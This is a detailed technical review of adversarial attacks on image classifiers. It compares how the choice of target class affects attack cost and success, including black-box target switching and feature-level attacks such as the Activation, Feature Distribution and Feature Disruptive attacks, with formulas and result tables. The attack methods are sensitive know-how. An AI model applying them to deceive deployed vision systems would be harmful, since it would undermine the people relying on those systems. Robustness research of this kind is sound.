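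They repeated the comparison with the iterative sign attack, and on Inception-v3 the least likely class did not need a larger change than a random one. This result is weaker than it looks because they tried only eight budgets per image, starting at 0.01 of the pixel range, then 0.025. The average maximum change was 0.011 for the least likely class and 0.012 for a random one, so the attack must have succeeded on most images at the smallest budget, where differences between targets don't show.

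Carlini and Wagner had reported results for their three cases two years earlier, using 1,000 images from each dataset. The table shows the average length of the perturbations, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

For ImageNet, their results table labels the outer columns "Untargeted" and "Least Likely", but the text describes them as the easiest and hardest of the 100 sampled classes. If the text is right, the hardest of the 100 classes required a perturbation 2.3 times as large as a random class did on Inception-v3. Weng, Zhang and colleagues found that the least likely class required one only 1.06 times as large on the same architecture. The two experiments used different images and settings, but a difference this large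 suggests that the least likely class is often much easier to reach than the hardest.

Even the hardest targets require only small changes to the image. A perturbation of length 2.22 spread over the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 input typically changes each value by about one unit on the 0 to 255 scale. When Carlini and Wagner minimised the largest change instead, the hardest target they tried needed about 2.5 units and the easiest about 1. An attacker who has full access to an undefended network, and can change each value by up to 16 units, can usually reach any target with enough steps.

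The choice of target class matters more when something else limits the attack, such as the number of steps. Carlini and Wagner let the one-step sign attack use whichever perturbation size worked best, but it still reached a random ImageNet target for only 2% of images and the hardest target for none. The iterative version reached these targets for 99% and 98% of images, respectively.

The target class's distance from the original class also matters when a network is defended. Wang and Zhang ran one-step attacks with a budget of 8 on a CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images. Accuracy fell from 89.8% on unaltered images to 55.8% under an untargeted attack, 55.4% when the target was the most confusing class, and 75.5% when it was the least likely class. The most confusing class was also the more damaging of the two targets on two other defended networks. These figures count any mistake,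 whether or not the network predicts the target class, and an attack that fails to reach a distant class often causes no mistake.

This is the reverse of the result on the undefended Inception-v3 in the previous section, where aiming at the least likely class caused more mistakes than an untargeted attack. Neither target is stronger in general. The longer distance to a remote class hardly mattered when the attack had 20 steps and twice the budget, but it mattered a great deal with one step against a defended network.

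### Choosing the target during the attack

Distance also matters to black-box attackers who query the model, because they make only a little progress with each query. SimBA, for example, tries one small change at a time and keeps it if the probability of the correct class falls. Square Attack does something similar with randomly placed square patches.

Tariolle and Yger argue in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) that untargeted attacks of this kind waste queries through "class drift". The attack lowers the probability of the correct class, but its objective doesn't control which other class becomes more likely. One change may raise the probability of malamute and the next that of tabby cat, so the image may approach several decision boundaries without crossing any.

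Their remedy is to run the attack untargeted for a few iterations and then switch to a targeted objective. The target is the wrong class with the highest probability at that moment, and the attack keeps it until the image is misclassified or the iterations run out. Switching after anywhere from 5 to 500 iterations worked about equally well.

They tested this on five ordinary ImageNet classifiers, with 100 images for each and a budget of 8. SimBA and Square Attack ran for at most 10,000 iterations, and Bandits, which uses its queries to estimate the gradient, ran for at most 5,000. The table shows the fooling rate, which counts any wrong label as a success.

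| Attack | ResNet-50, untargeted | ResNet-50, with switch | All five models, untargeted | All five models, with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 67% | 75% |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Bandits | 25% | 24% | 37% | 34% |

For comparison, Tariolle and Yger ran each attack a third time, aimed from the start at the class that the untargeted attack had reached. Aiming at this class, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance, did hardly better than the switch, with pooled rates of 76% for SimBA and 99% for Square Attack.

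The most prominent figure for query savings is a 43% reduction in iterations on ResNet-50, the model where the method helped most. Across all five models, the average number of iterations fell by only 29.5% for Square Attack and 4.8% for SimBA, and it rose by 3.7% for Bandits. These averages count each failed attack as having used its full iteration allowance, and most of Square Attack's reduction came from more attacks succeeding rather than from successful attacks finishing faster.

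Bandits gains nothing, probably because its gradient estimate already gives it a direction. As the push table in the previous section showed, an untargeted gradient step strongly favours the most confusing class, whereas an attack that only accepts or rejects random changes has no such guidance. Square Attack didn't benefit either with its normal margin loss, which compares the correct class with its strongest rival at every step. It fooled ResNet-50 on 98.7% of images with or without the switch. With cross-entropy, the switch raised the rate from 85% to 98%. Tariolle and Yger therefore describe their method as a substitute for the margin loss in attacks that don't use one.

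The choice of class accounted for nearly all the benefit. With a random target fixed from the start, SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 fell to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%, far below the untargeted versions. With the target fixed as the most confusing class of the unaltered image, SimBA reached 79%, compared with 80% for the switch, and Square Attack matched the switch at 96%. Running a few untargeted iterations first raised Square Attack's success rate to 99%, perhaps because its patches disturb the ranking more. SimBA always ended up choosing the most confusing class anyway.

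On two adversarially trained models, targeting a specific class made no significant difference. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or never did, which left few images where a better direction could have helped. The experiments covered only ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can drift among 999 wrong classes, and the effect may be smaller with ten classes.

### Does a larger image make the target cheaper?

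In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give a geometric argument that the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen label, rather than any wrong label, becomes negligible as images get larger. They then test the argument.

The argument treats an image with $n$ values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. If a region fills at least half of the cube, then the share of the cube farther than $\epsilon$ from that region is at most

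$$e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a length and not a limit on each pixel. At a distance of 1 this is about 4%, whatever the value of $n$. The diagonal of the cube for a 224 by 224 colour image is 388, so almost every point is very close to the region on this scale. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

In an untargeted attack, the region to reach consists of all the wrong classes together, which normally fills more than half of the cube. A single target class may fill only a small share $V$. The attacker then needs an additional distance of about

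$$\epsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi}\ln\frac{1}{V}}$$

to allow for its smaller size. For one of 1,000 equal regions, this is 1.48. Since $\epsilon_0$ doesn't depend on $n$, its effect on the average pixel shrinks as the image grows. The theorem states that, for a fixed mean squared change per pixel value, the extra cost of choosing the target tends to zero.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues show that real images violate the theorem's assumption that each class is spread fairly evenly through the cube. They measured the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that contained all the images of a class. This volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. The probability in the theorem is then below zero, so the theorem makes no prediction for such images.

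Their experiments are therefore the better evidence. They used pictures of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, pictures of 30 kinds of food, and pictures made by 10 image generators, where the task is to identify the generator. They shrank the same pictures to four sizes, trained 16 models at each size, and attacked the most robust one. For each model they found the mean squared change that targeted and untargeted attacks needed to succeed on 90% of the images. The next table shows the square root of the ratio of the targeted change to the untargeted one, which is the length of the targeted perturbation relative to the untargeted one.

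| Dataset and target | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, average target | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Seeds, hardest target | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food, average target | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food, hardest target | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Generators, average target | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| Generators, hardest target | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

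Choosing the label roughly doubled the perturbation. This ratio mostly fell as the images grew, but for the generators it rose again and ended about where it had started. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the perturbations there are so small that numerical fluctuations affect the ratio. Another possible reason is that the most robust generator model was a different type of network at 64, 256 and 400 pixels, so the row compares networks as well as sizes. The food models give the cleanest comparison because they were all adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and their average ratio fell at every step.

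Whether the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks narrows on larger images depends on the measure. For the food images, the typical change per pixel value fell from 4.5 to 1.9 units on the 0 to 255 scale for untargeted attacks, and from 8.5 to 3.1 for targeted ones, so the gap narrowed. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, and the gap in the total length of the perturbation grew from about 1.7 to 3.3. Larger images make a chosen label easier to reach in the sense that each pixel has to change less, which is probably what matters for visibility.

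These datasets have between 10 and 30 classes. In Carlini and Wagner's figures for ImageNet, which has 1,000, a random target needs a perturbation 3 times as large as the easiest target does, and the hardest target sampled needs one 7 times as large. With so many classes, the nearest wrong class is likely to be very near, so reaching a particular other class takes a relatively larger perturbation.

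### What a random target does to a measurement

The choice of target makes the most difference when the perturbation has to transfer to another network. In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) chose targets by their rank in the model's prediction, where the second-ranked class is the most confusing and the 1,000th is the least likely. They then measured how often another network gave the images the target label. The figures are for their most successful method, a feature-level attack.

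| Rank of the target | Targeted success rate on another network |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 37.98% |
| 10th | 21.10% |
| 100th | 11.2% |
| 500th | 5.12% |
| 1,000th | 1.74% |

The same attack's measured success rate is more than 20 times as high when the target is the most confusing class as when it is the least likely one. Much of the drop occurs near the top of the ranking, where the success rate almost halves between the 2nd and 10th most likely classes.

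A random target could come from any of these ranks, so one experiment on a few hundred images may happen to draw more easy targets than another. If the true success rate is 5%, the rate measured on 100 images with new random targets will vary by about 2 percentage points in either direction. If two attacks are tested on different draws, the weaker one could easily score higher. Gao and colleagues therefore gave every image a target of the same rank and reported each rank separately. They also tested random targets on 5,000 images.

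## How do attacks that change the hidden features work?

A feature-level attack uses an objective defined on the hidden features instead of the scores. The attacker still uses backpropagation to find how each pixel affects the objective, but usually starts from a hidden layer instead of the output.

Some of these attacks make the image's features resemble those of another class. Others destroy the features that support the source class, regardless of what replaces them. The Feature Distribution Attack is of the first kind and the Feature Disruptive Attack is of the second, but both are abbreviated FDA.

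### Copying the features of one photograph

The simplest way to make an image imitate another class is to copy the hidden features of one image from that class. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) do this in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* by minimizing the objective from the first section, $\|f_l(x') - f_l(x_g)\|_2^2$, where $f_l$ gives the features at layer $l$, $x'$ is the altered image and $x_g$ is a guide image from another class. They allow no pixel value to change by more than 10 units.

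A layer with only four activations might produce (4, 3, 1, 0) for a photograph of a husky and (1, 0, 3, 4) for the guide, a photograph of an airliner. The squared distance between them is 9 + 9 + 4 + 16 = 38. Its derivative with respect to each of the husky's activations is twice that activation's difference from the guide's value. The attack reduces the distance by pushing against the derivative, so it pushes the four activations with strengths −6, −6, +4 and +8. Each push weakens as the activation approaches the guide's value.

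Everything after layer $l$ depends on the image only through the features at layer $l$, so if the attack matched the guide exactly there, all later layers and the logits would match too. The layers before $l$ could still resemble the husky's. Matching an early layer would therefore make more of the network match the guide, but it is also harder. On Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, the attack removed about 88% of the distance to the guide at FC7, the last hidden layer, but only about a third of it at the second convolutional layer.

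The attack uses L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the objective's curvature from earlier gradients and keeps every pixel value within fixed limits. Sabour and colleagues also tried replacing the network with a linear approximation around the source image. The resulting perturbations reduced the distance by at most 20%, so the attack seems to depend on the network's curvature and not only on the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

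When an attack makes an image's hidden features match those of another image, the network nearly always predicts the other image's label. Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of ImageNet images and altered one image in each pair (the source) so that its features at layer FC7 matched those of the other (the guide). Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label. Other networks gave it the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

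The attacker needs one guide image and the network's weights up to the chosen layer. The network doesn't have to be trained. When Sabour and colleagues gave Caffenet random, mutually perpendicular weights, the attack came about as close to the guide at FC7 as it did on the trained network. They suggest that the weakness may come from the architecture. The result also means that features close to the guide's show that the attack worked as intended, but not that the layer encodes anything meaningful about airliners.

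The method assumes that ordinary distance at the chosen layer measures how alike two images are. It often failed at layer FC7 of a Caffenet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, although matching the logits was still easy. Sabour and colleagues think the fine-tuning may have distorted the features so that the distance between two images no longer measured their similarity well. The attack also did less well on low-resolution images and handwritten characters, where a successful perturbation sometimes had to be so large that traces of the guide image showed.

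### The Activation Attack

In 2019, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, adapted this idea for an attacker who wants the perturbation to work on a different model. Their Activation Attack minimises the distance between the altered image and a guide at layer $L$:

$$J = \|f_L(x_g) - f_L(x')\|_2$$

The distance is not squared here, but this makes no difference to the steps. The gradient of the distance points the same way as the gradient of the squared distance, and the attack rescales every gradient before using it:

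$$m_{k+1} = m_k + \frac{\nabla J}{\|\nabla J\|_1}, \qquad x'_{k+1} = Clip(x'_k - \alpha \, \text{sign}(m_{k+1}), \; 0, \; 1)$$

Here $m$ is the running total of gradients, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries. The attack takes 10 steps of size $\alpha = \epsilon/10$, so it can't exceed the budget. These steps take much less computation than L-BFGS-B. Apart from the optimiser, this attack differs from the earlier one mainly in how the attacker chooses the guide and the layer.

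The attacker chooses the guide image from a small library of labelled images, with 20 per class for ImageNet and 100 per class for CIFAR-10. The attacker draws a target class at random, then picks the image of that class whose features at layer $L$ are furthest from those of the source image.

Attackers have to choose which layer to perturb by experiment. Inkawhich and colleagues ran the attack at many depths and kept the layer whose perturbations worked best on a second model. To explain why some layers worked better than others, they measured the angles between the features of images from the same class and from different classes. On CIFAR-10, the best layers separated the classes well, although the layer with the widest separation was not always the best. In an ImageNet network, none of the layers they tested separated the classes well.

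Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues reported in their *Supplemental Material* that on ImageNet the attack usually missed the target class, even on the model they had used to compute the perturbation. The table gives the targeted success rate on that model, with a budget of about 18 units.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | ImageNet, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative sign attack | 98.86% | 89.27% | 97.44% |
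| Sign attack from a random start | 99.14% | 93.46% | 96.57% |
| Momentum sign attack | 99.05% | 91.41% | 99.99% |
| Activation Attack | 99.76% | 99.31% | 20.08% |

The first three are output-level attacks. The Activation Attack beat them on both CIFAR-10 networks but reached the target for only a fifth of the ImageNet images. It still changed the features enough to cause a mistake on 98.1% of those images, so about 78% ended up in a class that was neither the original nor the target.

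### Why one guide may be a poor aim

Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that moving an image's features close to those of a single guide example isn't good enough on ImageNet. ImageNet has many more classes and the features have many more dimensions, while the perturbation budget and number of steps are fixed. The attack covers only part of the distance to the guide, and the point where it stops may belong to another class.

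For example, suppose a layer has just two features. Typical huskies are at (0, 0), tabby cats at (5, 5) and airliners at (10, 0), and the rest of the network assigns each image to the nearest of these points. The guide is an unusual airliner at (10, 4), which the network still classifies correctly. If the budget lets the attack move a typical husky 60% of the way to the guide, the altered image ends up at (6, 2.4) and the network labels it a tabby cat. Moving it 60% of the way to the typical airliner would put it at (6, 0), which the network labels an airliner.

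Picking the library image furthest from the source may make this worse, because the source's features then have to move further and the choice could favour unusual examples. Inkawhich and colleagues propose aiming at the centre of the target class's features instead, but left this for future work.

Using a single guide can't fully explain the low success rate, however, because Sabour and colleagues also used single guides on ImageNet and reached the guide's class 95% of the time with a smaller budget. They matched the last hidden layer, which is only one set of weights away from the logits. The Activation Attack matched a layer at the end of the second of DenseNet-121's four blocks, so the last two blocks could still turn a small remaining difference in features into a different answer. Inkawhich and colleagues had chosen that layer because it gave the best results on another model, and a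 later one might have reached the target more often on the source model. Their attack also stopped after 10 steps, whereas Sabour and colleagues allowed up to 500 iterations in a related comparison. The low success rate is therefore evidence against combining one guide with a middle layer and few steps, but weaker evidence against using one guide in general.

### From one photograph to a whole class

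The Feature Distribution Attack replaces the guide with a learned description of the target class. For each class $c$ and chosen layer $l$, *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* trains a small auxiliary network to estimate the probability that the features at that layer came from an image of class $c$. Each auxiliary network has two hidden layers of 200 units and a single output. The original classifier's weights stay fixed.

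To attack a photograph of a husky, the attacker cuts the classifier off at layer $l$, attaches the auxiliary network for airliners and changes the pixels to maximise

$$p(y = t \,|\, f_l(x + \delta))$$

where $t$ is the target class, airliner. The attack can end at any set of features that the auxiliary network accepts as an airliner's, which avoids the dependence on one unusual example.

A second version also lowers the estimated probability of the source class $s$, for which it needs another auxiliary network:

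$$\lambda \, p(y = t \,|\, f_l(x + \delta)) - (1 - \lambda) \, p(y = s \,|\, f_l(x + \delta))$$

with $\lambda = 0.8$. A third version combines imitation with disruption by rewarding features that are far from the original ones. Write $p_l$ for the target's estimated probability at layer $l$, which the first version maximises, and $d_l$ for the distance between the altered and original features at that layer, divided by the length of the original features. The attacker then maximises

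$$p_l + \eta \, d_l$$

Although the weight $\eta$ is only one millionth, this version reached the target class on other models more often than the other two did. A likely reason is that the attacker maximises the probability by minimising a cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks once the auxiliary network is nearly certain. The attack then rescales the remaining gradient to the usual size before adding it to the running total, so even a tiny disruption term can determine which way the pixels change.

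An attacker needs much more for this method than for copying a guide. Training the auxiliary networks requires labelled images and full access to a classifier trained for the same task. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes at the 14 depths tested in DenseNet-121 would take 14,000 auxiliary networks. Most of the experiments used only 10 classes, and networks for all 1,000 were trained at just one layer in each of two classifiers. An attacker interested in only a few target classes would need far fewer networks.

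An auxiliary network is also a neural network, so a perturbation may fool it just as an output-level attack fools the original classifier. It may assign a high probability to "airliner" even though the features are unlike those of any real airliner. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives some reason to suspect this. They found that under the attack, the auxiliary networks at middle layers often gave the target class a high probability, but that this estimate fell sharply in the last few layers. They concluded that the single-layer attack does not reliably reach the target class even on the model used to compute it.

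To fix this, they applied the third version at several layers at once and added up the results:

$$\sum_l \lambda_l \, (p_l + \eta \, d_l)$$

The weights $\lambda_l$ are equal and sum to one. The researchers added layers one at a time, testing on separate images which one helped most, and stopped at five. They could also subtract the cross-entropy loss for the target class, multiplied by a constant. This term raised the target's probability in the final layers, where the feature-level objective alone had been weakest. In most of their tests, the most successful targeted attack on ImageNet combined feature-level and output-level objectives.

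### Learning to imitate a class

In all the attacks so far, the attacker solves a new optimisation problem for every image. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, instead train a generator, a network that alters any image to target one class. A smoothing filter and a clipping step keep the altered image within the budget. Once the generator is trained, each attack takes a single forward pass and needs no gradients.

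During training, a second network with fixed weights, called the discriminator, receives the altered images and real images of the target class. Write $P'$ for the softmax of its outputs on an altered image and $Q$ for the softmax of its outputs on a real member of the target class. The generator learns to minimise

$$D_{KL}(P' \| Q) + D_{KL}(Q \| P'), \qquad D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

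$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists of numbers are the same and grows as they become more different. The pairs of altered and real images are random and keep changing, so the generator can't just imitate one photograph and has to find changes that suit the target images as a group.

If the discriminator is an ordinary classifier and $Q$ gives the target class a probability of 1, the second divergence reduces to $-\log p_t$, the usual cross-entropy loss. The first divergence adds a strong penalty for traces of the source class. Suppose an altered photo of a husky gets a probability of 66% for airliner and 24% for husky, while a real photo of an airliner gets 0.01% for husky. The cross-entropy loss is only 0.42, but the husky term in the first divergence is $0.24 \times \ln(0.24/0.0001)$, about 1.87. The generator can greatly reduce its loss by removing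 the remaining evidence of the husky.

The objective has two remaining terms. The first applies the same comparison to copies of the images that the attacker rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured before altering them, so that the generator learns patterns that survive such changes. The second measures how similar the discriminator's features are for each altered image and each altered copy, and makes this pattern of similarities resemble the pattern among real images of the target class.

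Naseer and colleagues say that their method does not depend on class-boundary information, but how far this is true depends on the discriminator. If the discriminator was trained on ImageNet labels, the "features" are its 1,000 class scores, so the attack is output-level, although its objective requires much more than the target label. The description fits better if the discriminator was trained on unlabelled images. Its outputs are then general features with no classes attached, so the method is a true feature-level attack only in this case.

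The attacker needs a discriminator, 50,000 source images and 1,300 images of the target class, and has to train a separate generator for each target. The source images can come from a collection of paintings, for example. Training doesn't require labels, but someone still has to know that the target images show the right kind of object.

### Destroying the features that support the source class

The Feature Disruptive Attack of Ganeshan and colleagues weakens the activations that support the current prediction and strengthens the rest, at every layer.

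The attack must first identify which activations support the prediction. A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions with one activation per channel at each position, and each channel responds to a different pattern. For every position $(h, w)$, the attack computes $C(h, w)$, the mean activation across all channels, which Ganeshan and colleagues call the spatial mean. Activations above this mean on the unaltered image form the support set $S$, and those below it form a second set $N$. The sets stay fixed during the attack, even if an activation later crosses the mean.

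The objective for layer $i$ compares the sizes of the two sets of activations on the altered image:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \log \|a_N\|_2 - \log \|a_S\|_2 = \log \frac{\|a_N\|_2}{\|a_S\|_2}$$

where $a_N$ and $a_S$ are the lists of current activations in $N$ and $S$. The attacker wants this to be as large as possible.

Take the husky's activations from earlier, (4, 3, 1, 0), and treat them as four channels at a single position. Their mean is 2, so 4 and 3 belong to the support set, while 1 and 0 do not. The length of (4, 3) is 5 and the length of (1, 0) is 1, so the objective is $\ln(1/5) = -1.61$. Now suppose the perturbation changes the activations to (2, 1, 3, 2). The support set has shrunk to a length of $\sqrt{5}$ and the other set has grown to $\sqrt{13}$, so the objective rises to

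$$\ln \frac{\sqrt{13}}{\sqrt{5}} = 0.48$$

The derivative measures how strongly the attack pushes each activation. For an activation $a_j$, it is $-a_j / \|a_S\|_2^2$ if $a_j$ is in the support set and $a_j / \|a_N\|_2^2$ if it is in the other set.

| Original activation | Set | Push at the start | Altered activation | Push after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support | −0.16 | 2 | −0.40 |
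| 3 | Support | −0.12 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 1 | Other | +1.00 | 3 | +0.23 |
| 0 | Other | 0 | 2 | +0.15 |

At first the attack pushes hardest on the activation of 1, because doubling a small set is easier than halving a large one. It doesn't push the activation of 0 directly, so that activation can rise only as a side effect of changes made to move the others. The push against the support set grows as the set weakens, whereas the push from cross-entropy shrinks as the target class becomes nearly certain.

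The attack adds up these objectives over all $K$ non-linearities in the network, the functions between layers that, for instance, replace negative values with zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_i$$

Because the sum uses logarithms, halving the length of the support set adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, in any layer, so a layer with very large activations can't dominate the sum. Each early layer also has its own term, whose gradient passes through only a few layers to reach the pixels. Ganeshan and colleagues attribute the weaker results of output-level attacks on some deeper networks to vanishing gradients, and these shorter paths may help avoid that problem.

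*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* also tests a cruder, untargeted attack that uses only the disruption term of its third objective, which is the distance from the original features divided by their length. If every activation of the husky doubles, giving (8, 6, 2, 0), this distance is 1. For (2, 1, 3, 2) it is only 0.78. The doubled activations therefore score higher, even though their pattern is still that of the husky. The Feature Disruptive Attack's objective stays at −1.61 when all the activations double, so it rewards only a change in the balance between the two sets.

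This attack's objective doesn't depend on which of the weak activations grow. Raising the third activation to $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6, and leaving the fourth at 0 would give the same objective of 0.48 as (2, 1, 3, 2). But the squared distance to the airliner guide at (1, 0, 3, 4) would be about 18, compared with 6 for (2, 1, 3, 2), so (2, 1, 3, 2) would be a much better result for an attack that imitates the guide.

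Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that using the mean to identify support is also only an approximation. A high activation in a photograph of a husky may respond to snow in the background, and an activation just below the mean may help tell a husky from a malamute. Ganeshan and colleagues tried other thresholds, including the median, and found that the spatial mean worked best.

The attacker needs the network's weights and the image, but no guide, labels, training data or auxiliary networks. The objective doesn't use class scores, so it also applies to networks that have none, such as those that repaint a photograph in the style of a painting. But the attacker can't choose the new label, which is whatever class the disrupted features lead to.

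## How much of the original object remains inside the network?

Ganeshan and colleagues claim that output-level attacks leave much of the original object intact inside a network, and they tested this in three ways on ordinary ImageNet networks. They reconstructed images from the hidden features, measured how far the features had moved, and checked where the network ranked the old and new labels among the classes. The output-level attacks in these tests all take iterative sign steps, a method often called projected gradient descent (PGD), and differ only in their loss.

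### Reconstructing an image from its features

Feature inversion starts from the features that a layer produced for an image and searches for a new image that produces similar ones. If $x'$ is the attacked image and $f_l$ gives the features at layer $l$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f_l(x) - f_l(x')\|_2^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

If the reconstruction looks like a husky, the features at that layer still contain enough information to draw one.

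Many different images produce nearly the same features in a deep layer, so the penalty $R$ favours natural-looking ones, for example by discouraging abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Ganeshan and colleagues also strengthened the coarse patterns in each gradient, because their reconstructions otherwise consisted mostly of fine detail that a person couldn't interpret.

Inverting a layer near the end of Inception-v3 produced very similar reconstructions from an unaltered image and one altered by PGD, whereas the Feature Disruptive Attack left nothing recognisable. Inverting the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older network, gave a similar result with the least-likely-class attack.

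This evidence is weak because it consists of a few example photographs compared by eye. An attacked photograph of a husky still looks like a husky, so inverting any layer that keeps a detailed record of the image will produce a husky. The result is more informative for late layers, which discard much of that detail, but VGG-16 has two more hidden layers after the last one inverted. The reconstructions show that information about the object's appearance was still present at that depth, but not that the later layers used it to support the husky class.

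### How far the features move

The second test measures the cosine distance between the features of the unaltered image, $a$, and those of the attacked image, $b$:

$$1 - \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists of activations are proportional. When no activation is negative, as in the layer tested here, the maximum distance is 1, which occurs when the two images activate entirely different features. For the toy activations in the previous section, changing (4, 3, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 3, 2) gives a distance of 0.35, while doubling every activation gives 0.

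Ganeshan and colleagues averaged this distance over 1,000 images at the last hidden layer, which feeds the logits, for attacks that ran for 10 steps with a budget of 8. On ResNet-152, it was 0.60 for the least-likely-class attack and 0.81 for the Feature Disruptive Attack. On Inception-v3, it was 0.49 and 0.55, a much smaller difference.

*Supplementary for FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) gives the distances for five networks and three budgets. Each table cell lists the least-likely-class attack first and the Feature Disruptive Attack second.

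| Network | Budget 4, 5 steps | Budget 8, 10 steps | Budget 16, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.60 / 0.76 | 0.81 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.98 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.40 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.81 | 0.62 / 0.84 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.36 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.57 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.33 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.50 |
| PNASNet | 0.68 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 |

The Feature Disruptive Attack clearly moves the features most on every network at the smallest budget. At the largest budget, the least-likely-class attack moves them slightly further on Inception-ResNet-v2 and PNASNet. A second measure, the average shift in the rank of each activation, is still higher for the Feature Disruptive Attack in every case, though only slightly on those two networks. An output-level attack can therefore change the last hidden layer about as much as a feature-level one if its budget is large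 enough.

Earlier layers may be different. In a plot of all the layers of PNASNet, the distance was much higher for the Feature Disruptive Attack than for the output-level attacks. This is expected, because the Feature Disruptive Attack's objective has a separate term for every layer, whereas an output-level attack only has to change the earlier layers enough to alter the last one.

Cosine distance also doesn't measure how much information survives. Suppose an attack leaves the husky's two strong activations unchanged and adds others elsewhere, turning (4, 3, 1, 0) into (4, 3, 9, 8). The distance is 0.49, the same as for the least-likely-class attack on Inception-v3, yet the features that supported "husky" are intact. The table also lacks a baseline, such as the distance between two unrelated photographs, that would show whether 0.60 is large. The test favors the Feature Disruptive Attack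 because that attack's objective rewards nearly the same kind of change that the test measures.

### Where the old and new labels end up

The third test uses the source class's rank after the attack (OLNR) and the new label's rank before it (NLOR). Ganeshan and colleagues average both over the images whose label changed. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 with a budget of 4 and five steps.

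| Attack | Fooling rate | NLOR | OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, cross-entropy | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| Untargeted, margin loss | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| Least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The least-likely-class attack changes the prediction to a label that originally ranked low, but leaves the source class fairly high in the new ranking. The untargeted cross-entropy attack pushes the source class further down, but usually replaces it with a label that was already near the top. The Feature Disruptive Attack does well on both measures. Ganeshan and colleagues explain that an output-level attack either lowers the source class's probability or raises the target's, so it does well on only one measure.

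The push on each logit shows why. In a targeted cross-entropy attack, every class except the target is pushed down with a strength equal to its own probability. For the husky photograph with airliner as the target, a small step of size $\eta$ taken directly on the logits changes husky's lead over malamute by

$$-\eta \, (p_{husky} - p_{malamute})$$

Husky's lead over malamute shrinks while husky has the higher probability, but once the two are equal, the attack pushes both down equally hard. The attack can bring husky level with malamute, but nothing in the attack favors putting husky below it. The same holds for husky and every other losing class.

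In an untargeted attack, husky is pushed down with strength $1 - p_{husky}$ and every other class is pushed up. Husky's lead over class $j$ therefore changes by

$$-\eta \, (1 - p_{husky} + p_j)$$

which is always negative. Husky keeps falling relative to every other class, even after it has lost first place.

The next table applies these rules to the clearer husky photograph from the second section. It assumes that the attacker can change the logits directly in very small steps and stops each attack once its main logit has moved by about 6.

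| Class | Logit before | Logit after attack on airliner | Push at that point | Logit after untargeted attack | Push at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 6 | 2.6 | −0.26 | 0.0 | −1.00 |
| Malamute | 5 | 2.5 | −0.24 | 11.0 | +1.00 |
| Tabby cat | 1 | 0.8 | −0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Airliner | −3 | 3.1 | +0.54 | −3.0 | 0.00 |

After the attack on airliner, airliner has moved from fourth place to first and husky is second, so NLOR is 4 and OLNR is 2. Further steps would increase airliner's lead, but husky would stay second. After the untargeted attack, malamute has moved from second place to first and husky is third, so NLOR is 2 and OLNR is 3. This attack is still pushing husky down at nearly full strength, and a further drop of 3 logits would put it last.

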